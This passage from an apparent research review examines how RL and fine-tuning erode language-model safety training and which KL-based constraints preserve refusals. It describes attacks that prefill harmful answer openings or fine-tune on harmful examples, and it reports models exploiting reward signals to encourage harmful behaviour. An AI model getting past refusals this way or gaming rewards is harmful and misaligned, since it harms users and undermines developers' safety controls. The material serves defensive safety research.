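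The results also provide little evidence about the effect of the KL penalty. In the runs they trained themselves, Cho and colleagues set its coefficient β to 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model, and did not compare other values.

Much of the evidence for severe safety erosion in reasoning models involves supervised fine-tuning. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that OT-7B, a reasoning model made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered harmfully more than 40% of the time on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) finds that after harmless reasoning training, models can help with harmful requests while still recognizing that the requests are harmful, which simple forgetting would not explain.

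Reinforcement learning for agents can erode safety training in ways that ordinary refusal tests miss. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) describes Qwen and Llama instruct models trained to use a search engine. Given a harmful request, they still mostly refused or searched for something harmless. But when a short trigger made them search first, they issued a series of harmful queries, and their searches were less safe than those of the models they started from. GRPO reduced safety more than PPO did.

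Safety can also rise and fall over a full training pipeline. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested successive checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. On SORRY-Bench, another set of unsafe requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning cut this to 3.0% for the instruct branch and 8.9% for the reasoning branch. Preference optimization then raised both rates, and reinforcement learning lowered them to 3.9% and 7.6%. The data and objectives differed between stages, so these figures do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

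### On-policy training as a safety buffer

Safety training may help a model stay safe during reinforcement learning by making harmful responses too rare to reinforce. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested this in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* with 11 instruct models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO with a reward that sometimes favored harmful advice. The reward was another language model's prediction of how satisfied a simulated user would be. Half of the users wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drinking to cope with stress. A model could also please these users safely, for instance by asking them questions.

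The main measure was the gap between how much a model encouraged harm among users who wanted encouragement and how much it did so among other users. Larger models developed a smaller gap when the prompt described the model as a therapist (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but a larger gap with general advice and political questions (0.81 and 0.72). Adding the therapist role to the advice prompts removed the positive correlation. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but they also exploit subtle signs of what a user wants to hear.

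Eshuijs and colleagues put two 7-billion-parameter base models through the same therapist training to separate the effect of size from that of safety training. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, whereas chat models of the same size showed little or no harmful exploitation, so safety training provided the protection. They attribute the protection to on-policy sampling.

Their runs were short enough for this to work well. Each produced 3,000 responses, half of them to users who wanted encouragement. If a model gives such users a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, a run has only about a 1.5% chance of sampling one. A run with a million such attempts would sample about ten harmful answers, and GRPO could then reinforce them. The buffer may therefore weaken in long runs, even if nothing else changes.

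Testing a model beforehand does not reveal how strong its buffer is. The Qwen1.5 chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no gap, but the 4B model eventually became more exploitative than the two smaller ones. Eshuijs and colleagues trained only with GRPO, so they did not directly test their claim that off-policy methods bypass the buffer. They also did not list β among their training settings or study its effect.

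When Chen, Razin and colleagues removed their KL penalty (β = 0.05), average forgetting rarely changed, which suggests that on-policy sampling limited forgetting more than the penalty did. They measured forgetting on five tasks, two of which were safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

However, an average over five tasks can hide a loss of safety. After GRPO training on instruction following with the penalty, the 8B Llama model lost an average of 3.4 points, compared with 27.8 after supervised fine-tuning. A loss of 8.5 points on each of the two safety tests and none on the other three would also average 3.4. The published averages therefore do not show how β affected refusals alone.

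### Refusals in the first few tokens

Safety training can make a model refuse harmful requests by changing little more than how its answers begin. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. When Qi, Panda and colleagues started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2% without any further training. They also found that, on harmful answers, the KL divergence between the chat and base models was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

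An attacker who gets past the safe opening of an answer can therefore often get a harmful one. When the researchers started the chat model's answer with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57% of the time. Fine-tuning can also undo the safe opening quickly. Training on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps.

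RLHF does little to teach a model to refuse after a response has begun harmfully, because it scores only responses the model writes. Once the model's responses to harmful requests nearly always start with a refusal, harmful openings rarely appear in training. A reverse KL penalty has the same limitation, since it also compares the policy with the reference model only on prefixes the policy generates.

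The researchers therefore designed a fine-tuning objective that constrains early tokens more than later ones. It multiplies each token's usual gradient by

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}},$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the original safety-trained model. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. If a token has become ten times as likely, its gradient falls to 2% of the usual size at $\beta_t=2$, but only to 89% at $\beta_t=0.1$. The weight never becomes negative, so the constraint slows further movement without pulling the model back. Qi, Panda and colleagues also derive the objective from KL-regularized reinforcement learning with a separate coefficient at each position.

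After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully 4.6% of the time with this constraint and 88.9% without it. After fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries, the rate rose to 3.2% with the constraint and 23.4% without it, and the constrained model's summaries were nearly as good. The second result is more relevant to the off-prompt gap because it shows that a constraint computed on ordinary prompts can protect answers to harmful ones.

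The trade-off was worse for mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning on grade-school problems raised the rate of harmful answers to only 3.3%. The constraint lowered this to 2.0%, but reduced Llama's accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma lost no accuracy. All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. The same five positions may also be a poor choice for a reasoning model, whose response starts with a chain of thought.

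### Constraining particular words

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, constrain particular tokens wherever they occur. They select the 50 tokens whose probabilities on harmful requests rise most from a base model to its safety-trained version, including "I", "cannot" and "provide". During fine-tuning, a forward KL penalty keeps the model's relative probabilities for these tokens close to those of the reference model.

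They tested the method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news, with 10% harmful examples in the data. The figures show how often the model then complied with requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests:

| Penalty | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 73.0% |
| KL over 50 safety tokens | 69.0% |
| With larger weights on the most important tokens | 51.5% |
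| With a reference that partly ignores the prompt | 10.5% |
| With less of that correction later in the response | 13.5% |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens helped only slightly. The largest gain came from changing the reference. The safety-trained model itself becomes less likely to refuse when it is given a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, so matching its predictions there preserves little safety. Wang, Shi and colleagues therefore mix into the reference the predictions that the model makes without seeing the request. When the training data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning raised compliance with harmful requests only from 7% to 8%, so the method had little loss of safety to prevent.

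Other work tries to extend refusals further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains on preference pairs in stages and suppresses unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression rises from 3.3 to 9.0. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that software can detect from a model's internal activations that an answer is harmful, even deep into the answer, if it inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, so the model evidently still has the information it needs to stop.

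### Safety data, safety rewards and training order

Adding safety data trains the model on harmful prompts, which a KL penalty computed only on mathematics prompts cannot do. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, half the time placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. To preserve the model's other behavior, they also trained it on ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers. When an attacker began the model's answer with 40 harmful tokens, the attack's success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, while the model's win rate on a general chat test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The new model also lost less safety in later harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning could still undo its refusals.

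A KL penalty needs no such data, but if the reference complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, the penalty favors keeping that rate, whereas a safety reward can lower it. *AlphaAlign* (2025) checks whether the model refused and compares the result with a label for whether the request was harmful, so refusing a harmless request earns no credit. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) combines rewards for safety and mathematics in one run and sets the KL coefficient β to zero. The reward alone must then define safe behavior, and the model may exploit any errors in the safety classifier.

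Developers can also run safety training last, so that later capability training can't erode it, but the safety training may then harm the model's reasoning. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* reports that fine-tuning reasoning models on SafeChain, a large set of safe reasoning examples, lowered their accuracy by about 20% and still left harmful response rates near 10% in most cases. The paper's method, SafeReAct, brought those rates close to zero and lowered accuracy by less than 3% on two mathematics tests. *Beyond SFT* (2025) also finds that supervised safety training often harms reasoning, and that reinforcement learning balances safety and reasoning better.

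When safety training comes last, the reference is the capable model, and the penalty protects its abilities. *Safety Instincts* (2025) varied the penalty's weight β in this setting, using the model's own confidence as a reward for safe behavior. At β = 0.0001, the model resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on a reasoning test and 3.7 on a coding test. At β = 0.01, it resisted only 93.6%. At β = 0.001, it resisted 99.1% and kept its other abilities.

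*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) instead adjusts β so that every model ends with a KL of about 0.1 per token. It trains on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, and aims to keep models safe after later fine-tuning. Matching the KL across models allows a fair comparison between training methods, but does not show how much the size of the KL matters.
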